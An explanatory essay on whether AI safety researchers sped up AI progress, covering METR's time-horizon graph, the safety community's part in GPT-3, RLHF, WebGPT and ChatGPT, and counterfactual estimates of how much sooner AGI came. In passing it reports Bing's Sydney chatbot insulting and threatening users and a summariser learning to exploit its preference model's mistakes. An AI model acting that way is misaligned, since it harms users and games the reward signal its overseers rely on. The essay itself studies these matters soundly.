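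One LessWrong reader found the measurements very useful for forecasting but thought they were close to the last thing companies should compete on. Systems score highly if they can carry out long tasks, including tasks relevant to AI research, and such systems could help build their successors. The reader worried that a single number for comparing companies would become a target. Ngo has said that Barnes underestimates how much METR contributes to the speed-up, though he gave no estimate of his own.

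*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, by another LessWrong writer, calls METR's measure the main input to the timelines in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence that reached millions of people, including the American vice president. One of the scenario's authors disputes part of this, saying that they had formed their views and mostly finished writing before METR published the graph. The graph could still have made the scenario more convincing to readers.

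Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived, that METR timed a small and biased sample of its own peers, and that experts accepted the result because it lent rigour to a story they already believed. In a METR note (2026), one of the graph paper's main authors accepts a little of this, agreeing that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The note also corrects the common belief that a time horizon measures how long an AI can work on its own. If the graph speeds up the race, this misreading probably adds to the effect, because it makes the systems sound more independent than METR has shown them to be.

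A METR researcher, speaking only for themselves, answered the LessWrong reader. The researcher argued that companies already believe AI could soon improve itself and openly aim for it, while the public doesn't. Publishing therefore mostly informs people who know less, and METR helps policymakers and companies turn the information into safeguards. If the graph mainly drew investment into self-improving AI, the researcher said, companies would ask METR how to make their models better at acting alone, business customers would choose suppliers by time horizon, and company plans would set targets such as 16 hours by the second quarter. As precautions, METR didn't colour the models by company or publish a leaderboard, and it kept many tasks private. The researcher didn't favour publishing less often or seeking less publicity in the current climate.

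Unlike most replies to the charge, this answer names facts that would count against it. One of those facts may have begun to appear. A forecaster on LessWrong quotes Altman as expecting time horizons of days in 2026, which is a forecast in METR's unit, though not yet a target. However, someone at a frontier laboratory told the LessWrong reader that ordinary customers don't know or care about benchmarks, and that the company's interest in long tasks is unrelated to METR's. That person had a motive to say this, but was also in a position to know.

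The METR researcher's answer is less convincing for investors and governments. METR wants to inform them too, and a graph showing steady AI improvement may draw them towards the companies instead of towards regulation. Paul Christiano, who started the group that became METR, has an argument that would cover this case. He thinks that low investment in AI agents leaves "dry tinder" for a faster burst later, so investing more now will slow progress later. This is in tension with the researcher's defence that the graph draws little extra investment, because Christiano's argument makes extra investment a good thing. A defender who uses both should say which one METR's decision to publish depends on.

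### Whether the attention would have come anyway

People had heard of AGI before the community took it up. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". But this works as a defence only if founders and investors took AGI seriously before they met the community's arguments. Legg partly fits. He finished a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence in 2008, before LessWrong existed, but so few people were interested in the subject that he knew Yudkowsky anyway. Altman's own post counts against the defence. So does the trouble that DeepMind, a company created to build AGI, had in finding scientists who wanted to work on it more than fifty years after Good's article.

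Another reply is that governments can't respond to a danger that nobody has described. To support it, a defender would have to name a policy that reduced the danger and trace it back to the warnings. A commenter under Ngo's post offers partial support, arguing that campaigners for a pause owe a great deal to the laboratories for talking about extinction, because without those statements a campaigner visiting a senator would look like a complete outsider. henryaj adds that the head of almost every leading laboratory now favours slowing or pausing, but thinks Hassabis's proposal, an American regulator for models that companies choose to submit, is much too little and too late. These comments are decent evidence that the warnings made limits respectable to discuss, but neither writer traces an actual limit to the warnings.

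The reply that warnings were needed can justify Bostrom's book without justifying anyone's decision to build what the book describes. Under Ngo's first post, one commenter asked whether people in AI safety should stop talking publicly about superintelligence, or even dismiss it as hype in the hope of bursting the AI bubble, and thought they shouldn't. Another answered that ordinary ethics is enough, meaning telling people important truths and not founding companies that advance capabilities. Someone who took that advice would have issued all the warnings without starting any of the companies.

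Defenders also say that products would have brought the attention anyway, and Ngo's own account supports this. He calls the launch of ChatGPT one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI because of the many billions invested afterward. If investors were waiting for something that worked, years of essays about superintelligence probably attracted much less money than ChatGPT did. But people who took AGI seriously had founded the company that made it, so defenders also have to show that someone else would have made a similar chatbot. The commenter who defends the laboratories says that Google, Facebook and the universities would have carried on without them, "slower and in a less focused way". This concedes that the laboratories sped up progress somewhat, by an amount that depends on how well others would have replaced them.

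### Leo Szilard's secret

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might release enormous energy. As henryaj tells it, Szilard filed a patent the next year, kept his findings from other scientists and urged his colleagues to do the same, and pressed the United States to build a bomb only when he believed Germany was building one. henryaj thinks the AI safety community should also have tried secrecy first instead of going straight to building, since it isn't obvious that anyone else was spending millions on training language models, or wanted to.

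Keeping results secret had mixed success even for Szilard. In early 1939 he asked a few physicists not to publish how many neutrons a uranium atom releases when it splits. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published. Soon afterwards two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about uranium explosives. American journals did hold back later papers, once scientists there had agreed to it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had no comparable result to withhold. They argued from premises that anyone could find in a library, so one person's silence would not have suppressed the argument.

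The comparison fits technical methods better. Ngo thinks that the paper on scaling laws did a lot to alert academic researchers to AGI, and a commenter notes that OpenAI held it back for about six months. An independent researcher known as Janus knew more than a year before most people that language models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step, and Ngo understands that she avoided publicising it for fear of speeding up AI development. Another commenter pressed EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, to keep quiet about the same technique, and now doubts that this made any difference. Staying silent also hurt some researchers. Jan Kulveit's group in Prague chose not to write up several ideas for making models more capable in early 2023, and he says that it got almost no credit and had trouble keeping staff and raising money.

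Szilard's second plan is a clear case of a warning that led to building. In August 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, telling President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb was possible and that Germany might be working on one. But he wanted the American government to respond by backing the research, whereas most people who wrote about AGI risk weren't asking anybody to build AGI. His fear of Germany more closely resembles Altman's fear of Google in 2015. Germany never came near a working bomb, but the Allies couldn't be sure of that until late in the war. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, Szilard petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but the project no longer needed his agreement.

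## What safety researchers contributed to large language models and ChatGPT

Some members of the AI safety community worked on large language models themselves. In *What just happened?*, Ngo makes four claims about their part in ChatGPT and its rivals. First, Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to enlarge its language models, partly to give safety researchers something worth studying. Second, safety researchers developed RLHF on those models, which led to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Third, several of them worked on WebGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. Fourth, Geoffrey Irving then left OpenAI for DeepMind and got it to build large language models of its own. Papers and interviews from the time support much of the first two claims. The third depends more on Ngo's memory and contacts, though he was at OpenAI for some of it.

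### Enlarging GPT-2 and GPT-3

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge quantity of text. Researchers measure its size in parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI's first such model, GPT-1, was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever and drew little notice. Amodei was overseeing safety research, including a 2017 project in which people taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by repeatedly choosing the better of two short clips. He wanted to try the same method on something closer to real human concerns. In 2019 he told Hao, "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with". He wanted the model to be strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values.

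Amodei gave this reason before GPT-3 came out, so he can't have invented it afterwards as an excuse. But Hao reports that he had other reasons too. GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, led him to think that enlarging language models might be the fastest route to AGI. OpenAI had warned that people could misuse GPT-2, and a bigger model could make that worse. Amodei concluded that OpenAI should build the bigger model as fast as possible, to extend its lead, but not release it immediately. Ngo's understanding is that Amodei also wanted a lead over China.

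Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Amodei wanted to use all of them on one model, GPT-3. Many colleagues doubted that this would work, and some argued for increasing the size gradually, which they thought would be more measured and predictable. Sutskever, Brockman and Altman backed Amodei, but for reasons that had little to do with safety. Sutskever wanted to test his own ideas about scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to attempt the most ambitious project he could. Safety was therefore one of several arguments for GPT-3.

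GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as any comparable model before it. The extra size gave later products most of their raw ability. GPT-3 could often do a new task after reading a few examples in the user's request, with no further training. Its developers presented this as a gain in performance, and Amodei is listed last on their paper, where the senior researcher's name usually goes. Scale also brought in money. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the last holdout at Microsoft against investing in OpenAI until researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019.

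Christiano denies Mallaby's claim that he favoured this scaling. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the plan inside OpenAI, while Irving supported it. Irving told Mallaby that his team had struggled to get language models to follow instructions, and "Then we were like, OK, let's just make the language models stronger." Christiano isn't an author of the GPT-2 or GPT-3 paper, which fits his denial, but this is weak evidence because Irving supported the plan and isn't an author of either paper.

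Christiano may have objected inside the company, but Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team, which Amodei ran. Ngo thinks outsiders therefore took Christiano's good judgment about alignment as a point in favour of OpenAI's strategy. He adds that he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI did no better.

Readers challenged Ngo's claim that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back the scaling laws paper, which Amodei's team published in January 2020. One commenter pointed out the six-month delay, and another said a well-placed source had told them years ago that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo replied that he had inferred the claim from Amodei's role as team leader and senior author. He still found it odd that a paper would come out against its team leader's wishes, and suspected the source of being too kind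 to Amodei, but he withdrew the claim. Nobody in the discussion disputed that Amodei led the work, so the retraction affects what can be said about his motives but not his contribution.

### Human feedback and InstructGPT

Christiano's larger aim was to find out how people could supervise an AI on work too difficult for them to check, a problem known as scalable oversight. In his proposal, iterated amplification, a model first learns to imitate a person. Many copies then work together on a problem too hard for one, a new model learns to imitate the group, and the cycle repeats. Irving proposed debate, in which two AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed training AI assistants on easier tasks so that they could help people judge harder ones. All three justified RLHF as a first step towards such methods.

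Christiano says he tried RLHF on language models in mid-2017 with Radford's help, but the results didn't look promising enough to scale up. Irving joined OpenAI that year, convinced that language was the most important area to study. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure because GPT-2 was still in development. The team finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind.

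The team next used RLHF to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* explains that the summariser practised a million times, and that the model that predicts people's preferences scored each attempt. The researchers also penalised the summariser for moving too far from its starting version, which had learned by copying human summaries. People preferred the summaries it wrote after this training to the ones Reddit users had written, though many of those weren't very good.

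*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, justified the project on the grounds that the data and measures available for training were increasingly holding language models back. This reason had nothing to do with catastrophe, and anyone trying to make a better product would have had the same problem. Their co-authors included Radford, who had led the work on GPT-1, as well as Amodei and Christiano.

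InstructGPT, which OpenAI introduced in early 2022, applied the method to requests of all kinds. A plain language model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, while InstructGPT was trained to answer it. OpenAI's labellers preferred answers from a small version of InstructGPT to those from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

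Ngo calls these papers impressive engineering, but thinks a farsighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same. He points out that Christiano's theory relied on imitating people being safe, while the papers went beyond imitation to reinforcement learning because it performed better. He also says that the next step that RLHF was supposed to prepare for more or less never came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither got very far. This lack of follow-up is better evidence than anything he says about motives, because other people could check what OpenAI published. But research plans often fail, so it doesn't prove that Christiano, Irving and Leike never intended to do the later work.

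### WebGPT and ChatGPT

John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, had sympathies on both sides. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early attempt to turn worries about AI into practical research questions, but he worked mainly on reinforcement learning and invented the algorithm that the summarising team used. By 2021 he was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model search the web before answering a question. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting this as an alignment project, arguing roughly that a model able to look things up would be more honest. The argument persuaded several researchers who had come to OpenAI because of alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders.

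A commenter under *What just happened?* who worked on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, but not on WebGPT, remembers telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good account of how the project would help.

As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with ideas from InstructGPT. A researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". WebGPT already had a question-and-answer format and had been trained with human feedback, and the team left out its web browsing, which was unreliable. OpenAI publicly linked ChatGPT to InstructGPT at the launch in November 2022, calling it InstructGPT's "sibling". Ngo bases the WebGPT connection only on his own understanding and the account of one researcher he doesn't name.

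It is also unclear how many people on the ChatGPT team cared much about alignment. When a reader asked, another replied that Leike had announced ChatGPT on Twitter, but the first reader couldn't find the post and wondered whether the other was thinking of a different model. Ngo doesn't remember how the team justified the launch in terms of safety, if it did.

People also disagree about how much RLHF added to ChatGPT. Christiano has argued that ordinary training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his post defending his work, one reader said that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Another thought that people were excited mainly because ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that a chatbot built with cruder methods would have impressed a journalist or investor just as much.

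Two versions of OpenAI's model allow a partial test of how much human feedback improved chatbots. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to copy the answers that human reviewers had rated highest. It trained text-davinci-003, released days before ChatGPT, with full reinforcement learning against a model of people's preferences. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest. A reader who had run small Turing tests on the older version found its conversation unimpressive, and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. But OpenAI may have changed the training data or other methods between the two versions. The older one also learned from human ratings, so the comparison can't show how good a chatbot would have been without human feedback.

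Ngo also compares ChatGPT with Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and that insulted and threatened some of its users. He writes that Sydney didn't have RLHF, and takes its behaviour as a sign that RLHF made ChatGPT pleasant to use. One of Christiano's critics had made the same argument in 2023, but said it held only if the writer Gwern had guessed correctly how Microsoft trained Sydney. Ngo states the guess as a fact. Sydney also ran on an early version of GPT-4, so training wasn't the only difference between it and ChatGPT. RLHF probably did make ChatGPT noticeably better to talk to, but neither comparison shows how much.

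### Geoffrey Irving at DeepMind

For years, DeepMind's leaders had ideas about how to reach AGI that didn't include large language models. Hassabis thought that language alone was of limited value because a model that had only read about the world had no direct contact with it. Irving arrived from OpenAI in October 2019 and circulated a paper he had written there, arguing that this problem was exaggerated. He reasoned that people do have contact with the world and put what they learn into words. Mallaby says that Irving's arrival tipped DeepMind toward large language models. Irving knew, but couldn't say openly, that OpenAI already had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and he told his new colleagues that they needed to do better.

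Hao gives more of the credit to GPT-3, saying DeepMind put more resources into language models because of it after OpenAI made it available in mid-2020. The two accounts are compatible, since Irving could have made the argument and DeepMind could have accepted it because of GPT-3. Both accounts trace DeepMind's shift to people who had worked on safety at OpenAI.

In 2020 Irving and his colleague Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Others took over enlarging it, and Irving went on to lead Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its developers presented Sparrow as a way to improve alignment, and Ngo says it was important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main AI model. Hassabis, who had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His earlier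 doubt makes this good evidence that RLHF was valuable for building a product.

Irving's side also had a safety argument for the change of direction. Ngo recalls people at DeepMind saying that language models were a safer path to AGI than the reinforcement learning agents DeepMind had specialised in, so speeding up language models would reduce the danger. Ngo thinks this was mostly a rationalisation. He argues that anyone who feared reinforcement learning should have been very reluctant to pioneer RLHF, yet alignment researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all built large language models and then applied RLHF to them. He takes this as significant evidence that the argument was insincere.

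His inference is too quick. The summarising team at OpenAI began with a model that had learned from human writing and penalised it for straying far from that starting point, whereas an agent that learns everything from rewards has no such constraint. A researcher could sincerely fear training from rewards alone and still think OpenAI's method was acceptable. Ngo has a better point when he says that AI progress turned out to depend heavily on language models, so speeding them up advanced capabilities very directly, whatever the researchers believed.

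### What Yudkowsky praised

Ngo's post seems to describe mistakes that people should have seen coming. But one commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky, the community's best-known pessimist, very much liked the RLHF paper when it appeared. If Yudkowsky saw no harm in the work, it is harder to argue that Christiano should have foreseen any.

Another reader corrected the commenter, pointing out that Yudkowsky had been writing about the later paper on summaries, not the original 2017 paper, and seemed pleased with one part of it. The researchers had found that a model's summaries get worse if it is trained too hard to score well with a second model that predicts human preferences. The summariser learns to exploit the second model's mistakes and gets high scores for text that people dislike. People worried about powerful AI expect a similar problem on a larger scale, where a machine pursues a target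 that only roughly matches what its makers want. Yudkowsky joined in to explain that he had been happy that the researchers realised "this breaks down if you load it too much" and then measured how much. He called this unprecedented at the time. The first commenter had taken another approving post of his as a sign of broader appreciation.

Ngo called Yudkowsky's reaction surprising and useful evidence. He said it might move him a bit from thinking the work "went badly in a predictable way" towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. He added that he and Yudkowsky have quite different ideas of good science.

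The evidence may not support even this partial change. By his own account, Yudkowsky was praising a careful measurement of how the method fails, which doesn't mean he thought developing it was wise. His reaction also has no bearing on the decision to build GPT-3 as fast as possible, or on WebGPT, which some people inside OpenAI objected to.

### Why the line blurs

Ngo explains the blurring by dividing research into types. The first tackles the hard parts of the alignment problem directly, the second is supposed to produce more of the first, the third more of the second, and so on. In his history, which he admits is very stylised, MIRI's work and Christiano's early theory were of the first type. Christiano's work at OpenAI was of the second, and people began to treat it as typical alignment research. Amodei's work was of the third, because he enlarged the models so that work like Christiano's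 could go on, and people began to see him as typical of those who cared about alignment. Each justification depended on the one before it, and Ngo says that almost nobody publicly questioned the weak ones. Later, Anthropic described building a general assistant as a way to "tackle alignment directly".

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that progress on alignment will almost inevitably make products better and speed up investment, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, such as ignoring an instruction. He therefore finds evidence that alignment research had this effect far from decisive. He also defended trying RLHF before more ambitious methods. If researchers had started with debate and it had seemed to work, he argued, they wouldn't have known whether the debating helped or the model had simply learned from the human judgments.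 Marks has a stake in this because his job resembles Christiano's, and he acknowledges that he would have made the same choices.

*Safetywashing* measured how closely safety benchmarks correlate with general capabilities. A co-author reported under Ngo's post that about half the benchmarks they tested were highly correlated, including those for how well a model matches human preferences, so more capable models tended to score higher on them. This supports Marks's view that the overlap is real, but it also suggests that the overlap isn't total, because the other half were less strongly correlated. The correlations don't show whether work on a benchmark made models more capable.

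Ngo accepts that researchers shouldn't avoid a question just because it bears on capabilities. He objects to research that mainly tests whether something will work in the short term. He prefers work aimed at explaining something puzzling, and he praises a few studies that did this despite their relevance to capabilities. Sorting projects this way would be more useful than sorting them by name or by whether a company profits from them, though researchers can easily claim to be "trying to understand" something.

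Marks's argument rebuts the view that a project can't be alignment research if it improves a product. But even if useful alignment work usually improves products, work that improves products may not usually be useful for alignment. WebGPT improved a product, but the case that it helped with alignment still depends on whether being able to search the web makes a model more honest.

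## Testing the reply that someone else would have done it

Safety-minded researchers helped to build ChatGPT. Their defenders often argue that these researchers were replaceable, meaning that someone else would have done the same work if they had refused. This is often true, but defenders tend to treat it as showing that the researchers had no effect, even though someone else might have done the work later.

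### How much sooner

To work out how far somebody sped up a development, take the date on which it would have happened without them and subtract the date on which it did happen:

speed-up = date without the person − actual date

Nobody can observe when a discovery would have been made without the person who made it, so any estimate has to weigh several possibilities. Suppose a researcher publishes a new training method, and there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival would have found it six months later and a 20 per cent chance that nobody would have found it for three years. The expected speed-up is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 year. Someone else would probably have found the method within six months, yet the expected speed-up is twice that long. More than half of it comes from the unlikely case, which people may overlook when they say that someone else would "probably" have done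 it. The speed-up is zero only if the rival would have published on the same day.

Bringing a method forward by a year need not bring AGI forward by a year, and critics who assume it does are making a different mistake. If the next advance depends on better chips, companies may have to wait for them anyway. If a quarter of the gain carries through, AGI arrives three months earlier.

It is also a mistake to assume that a rival's actual schedule shows when the work would have been done without the person, because rivals watch one another. A laboratory that planned to finish in June may have chosen June because it had heard that a competitor would finish in January. Without that competitor, it might have taken another year. A defender who cites the June deadline needs some reason to think the laboratory would have kept to it without the competitor.

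There is a good general case that someone else would have done the same work. In the early 1960s the sociologist Robert Merton, working with Elinor Barber, studied 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. He concluded that this was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by rivals if publication hadn't led them to stop. The neutron measurements that Szilard wanted to keep secret in 1939 are an example of independent discovery, since teams in Paris and New York made them within weeks of each other.

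But Merton picked his cases because somebody had repeated the discovery, so we can't use them to estimate how often a rival is close behind, and in some of them the second discovery came years later. He also thought great scientists mattered because each made many discoveries that would otherwise have taken several people to make. He counted Lord Kelvin in at least 32 cases of multiple discovery. If Amodei or Irving was like that, it would have taken several people to replace him, and it isn't enough to show that somebody else could have done any one of the things he did.

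### Christiano's defence and Habryka's numbers

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He argued that RLHF was not very important to AI companies' revenue at the time, because imitation learning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and cruder methods could fix the obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but by then it would also be more certain that somebody would develop it. He added that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution was presumably a small part of total progress. He accepted that the details of a case could overturn this presumption.

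The argument from numbers is weak for Christiano himself. Long after publishing the post, he added a footnote with a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a per cent in that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. But averages across safety researchers are a poor guide to the effect of someone in the top 100.

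The post mentions ChatGPT only in a footnote. This is a serious gap in a post that plays down the commercial importance of RLHF, because the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users that same month. Christiano discussed ChatGPT in the comments after Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, raised it. Their exchange produced the only detailed estimates of how far RLHF and ChatGPT moved the date of AGI. People often quote these estimates without saying whose they are.

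| Figure | Who gave it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI | Habryka | It set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation |
| Total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion | Habryka | A broad count that includes spending inside large companies |
| Investment rose by 2–5 per cent | Christiano | Both of Habryka's figures are right |
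| AGI comes 1–2 weeks sooner | Christiano | The rise lasts; if it lasts one year, the effect is under a week |
| AGI comes 1–4 weeks sooner because of the ChatGPT release | Christiano | An overall guess that he hadn't thought about much |
| AGI comes 8–16 weeks sooner because of ChatGPT | Habryka | The extra money aims more directly at AGI, and there is a small chance that ChatGPT made the race much worse |

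Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because he had not realised how broadly Habryka was counting investment. Once he did, he was probably happy to accept it as a rise of 2–5 per cent. They ended up disagreeing about whether ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by weeks or a few months.

Christiano's "few days" is an estimate for his own work, while his and Habryka's estimates in weeks are for ChatGPT as a whole. Critics therefore can't directly compare Habryka's 16 weeks with Christiano's few days. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make his estimate for RLHF alone at least four to eight weeks. Christiano's own share would be smaller, because Irving and others also worked on RLHF.

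Habryka derived the $10 billion after the fact. He guessed that AI investment varies from year to year by about half, and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. Product success would then account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to be responsible for 8–20 per cent of that to reach $10 billion. He thought this plausible for the biggest AI product in years.

Christiano had objected that if every important event gets that much credit, the credits add up to far more than the total. He later pointed out that his objection was flawed because the squares of independent effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each be responsible for $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100².

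### Recalculating the weeks

A simple model, which neither man set out, gives a check on these estimates. Suppose spending on AI grows by a fixed proportion *g* every year, and ChatGPT permanently raises the level of spending by a proportion *b*. Companies then reach each level of spending ln(1 + *b*) ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years earlier than they otherwise would have. If spending doubles every year, for example, a 5 per cent rise brings it forward by about four weeks.

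| Extra spending | Sooner, if spending grows 30% a year | Sooner, if spending doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 4 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| 5 per cent | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 10 per cent | 19 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 20 per cent | 36 weeks | 14 weeks |

Some AI progress doesn't depend on money, so extra investment would bring AGI forward by less than it brings spending forward. Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks for a 2–5 per cent rise in spending is therefore reasonable if spending was going to double every year. If it was going to grow by 30 per cent a year, his estimate looks several times too low. The speed-up depends just as much on total investment. Another commenter thought Habryka's figures were inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion in 2023. An extra $10 billion would raise that by a fifth and bring spending forward by three to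 eight months at those two growth rates. A defender who argues that Habryka overestimated total investment ends up with a larger speed-up.

Investment has grown enormously since then. Ngo reports that AI accounted for 39 per cent of America's real GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. The world spends over $500 billion a year on that production, so the five companies' investment, not all of which goes to AI, exceeds the highest figure Habryka gave for the whole field in 2023.

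When spending grows fast, a fixed rise puts it fewer weeks ahead. This supports Christiano's argument only if ChatGPT didn't cause the growth. If it did, the effect gets bigger every year. Suppose spending would have grown by 50 per cent a year and ChatGPT raised this to 60 per cent. Spending would then be eight weeks ahead after one year and about 25 weeks ahead after three. Christiano himself noted that the answer depends partly on how much of the growth would have happened regardless. Later investment figures can't settle this, because they would look the same whether or not ChatGPT caused the growth.

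One of Christiano's own arguments allows a rough check. He said ChatGPT had so much influence because people badly underestimated language models, and that they would eventually have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. That happened on 14 March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT's release. If the boom would otherwise have started then, ChatGPT brought it forward by fifteen weeks, close to the top of Habryka's range. Christiano could still defend a speedup of one to four weeks for AGI by arguing that most progress in that period didn't depend on the boom. But the boom might also have started later than GPT-4's release, because without ChatGPT's success OpenAI might have offered GPT-4 mainly to software developers, as it had done with GPT-3.

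### Who would have replaced them

Christiano's defence relies heavily on the claim that imitation would have worked almost as well as RLHF, because it implies that the product could have been built without RLHF or its inventors. In *What just happened?*, Ngo objects by citing the InstructGPT result, in which OpenAI's labellers preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Barnes, of METR, suggested that the small model had probably overfitted, because OpenAI had trained it against labellers' judgments. It may have learned the habits that labellers reward without becoming as useful to anybody else. Ngo finds this plausible but doesn't think it changes much.

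A bigger problem with the objection is that the result counts against Christiano only if the large model had been trained to imitate good answers. Ngo says it had, in words he inserts into a quotation from OpenAI, and cites a chart in the InstructGPT paper. But OpenAI's original sentence mentions only a GPT-3 model. If OpenAI meant ordinary GPT-3, it was comparing a small model trained to answer people with a huge one trained only to continue text. A small model trained with RLHF would easily win that comparison, but one trained by imitation might win it too.

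The other half of the defence is that someone else would have developed RLHF. Habryka said that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He put that interval at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years. DeepMind used RLHF for Sparrow before ChatGPT came out, but Irving, who led that project, had also come from OpenAI.

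Unlike most people who use this defence, Christiano named someone he thought would have done the work instead. He said John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was an expert in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano said Schulman would obviously have done the same work "or something else equally good". Habryka objected that Schulman also had safety motives, and thought he wouldn't have worked on RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this and thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

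Schulman's case is good evidence that RLHF would have arrived soon without Christiano, but poor evidence that it would have done so without the AI safety community.

### When the replacements are worried too

Ngo expects that the ChatGPT team launched it because they thought someone else would if they didn't. He adds that the people most likely to do so were also researchers who said they cared about alignment and were telling themselves the same thing.

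Imagine three AI companies, all founded by people who fear AGI. Company A would release a chatbot in January 2022, B in April and C in July. Company D, whose founders have never worried about AGI, would release one in July 2024. For simplicity, suppose that none of them changes its plans because of the others.

If A had never existed, the first chatbot would have come from B three months later, so A's speed-up is three months. If B had never existed, A would still have released in January, so B's speed-up is zero, and so is C's. But if none of the three had existed, the first chatbot would have come from D, thirty months after A's release. Each founder can truthfully say that their company made little or no difference, and the three separate effects add up to only three months, but together the companies sped up the first chatbot by two and a half years.

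The Shapley value, a method from economics, divides a joint result by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. Any of the three companies alone would have beaten D by at least 24 months, so each gets eight of those months. Only A and B could have supplied the next three, so each gets one and a half more. Only A could have supplied the last three, so it gets them all. Of the 30 months, A's share is 12.5, B's is 9.5 and C's is 8. This is a reasonable way to share out responsibility after the event, but a bad guide to what A can achieve by closing down on its own, which is still a delay of three months.

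In a 1975 paper on the excuse that "it makes no difference whether or not I do it", Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, troubled by the harm they have done, each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a harm too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the total harm. The same reasoning answers a researcher who says that speeding up AGI by a few days can't matter.

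It doesn't quite address the case of company B, which made no difference given what A and C were doing. Derek Parfit discussed this kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, but Parfit argued that both acted wrongly because together they killed him. These arguments are about blame, and they don't show that AGI would have come later if one company had stopped. A critic who claims that still has to say when AGI would have come without that company.

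It therefore matters how far behind the real company D was. Christiano pointed out in the same discussion that researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design that GPT models use, and that Radford's work on GPT-1 had nothing to do with alignment. Another commenter mentioned Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google engineers, whose chatbots were already impressing people. It seemed to rely mostly on models trained on role-play dialogue, though it may have used RLHF as well. So a chatbot from outside the community was probably much less than thirty months away. Nobody in the discussion argued in detail for the separate claim that such a chatbot would have drawn as much investment as ChatGPT.

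Some companies have since written versions of the argument into their safety policies. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes a Google DeepMind framework, which says that if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI reserved the right in 2025 to relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Each policy is sensible for one company, but three companies with similar models could each cite the other two and honestly conclude that their own release was nearly harmless.

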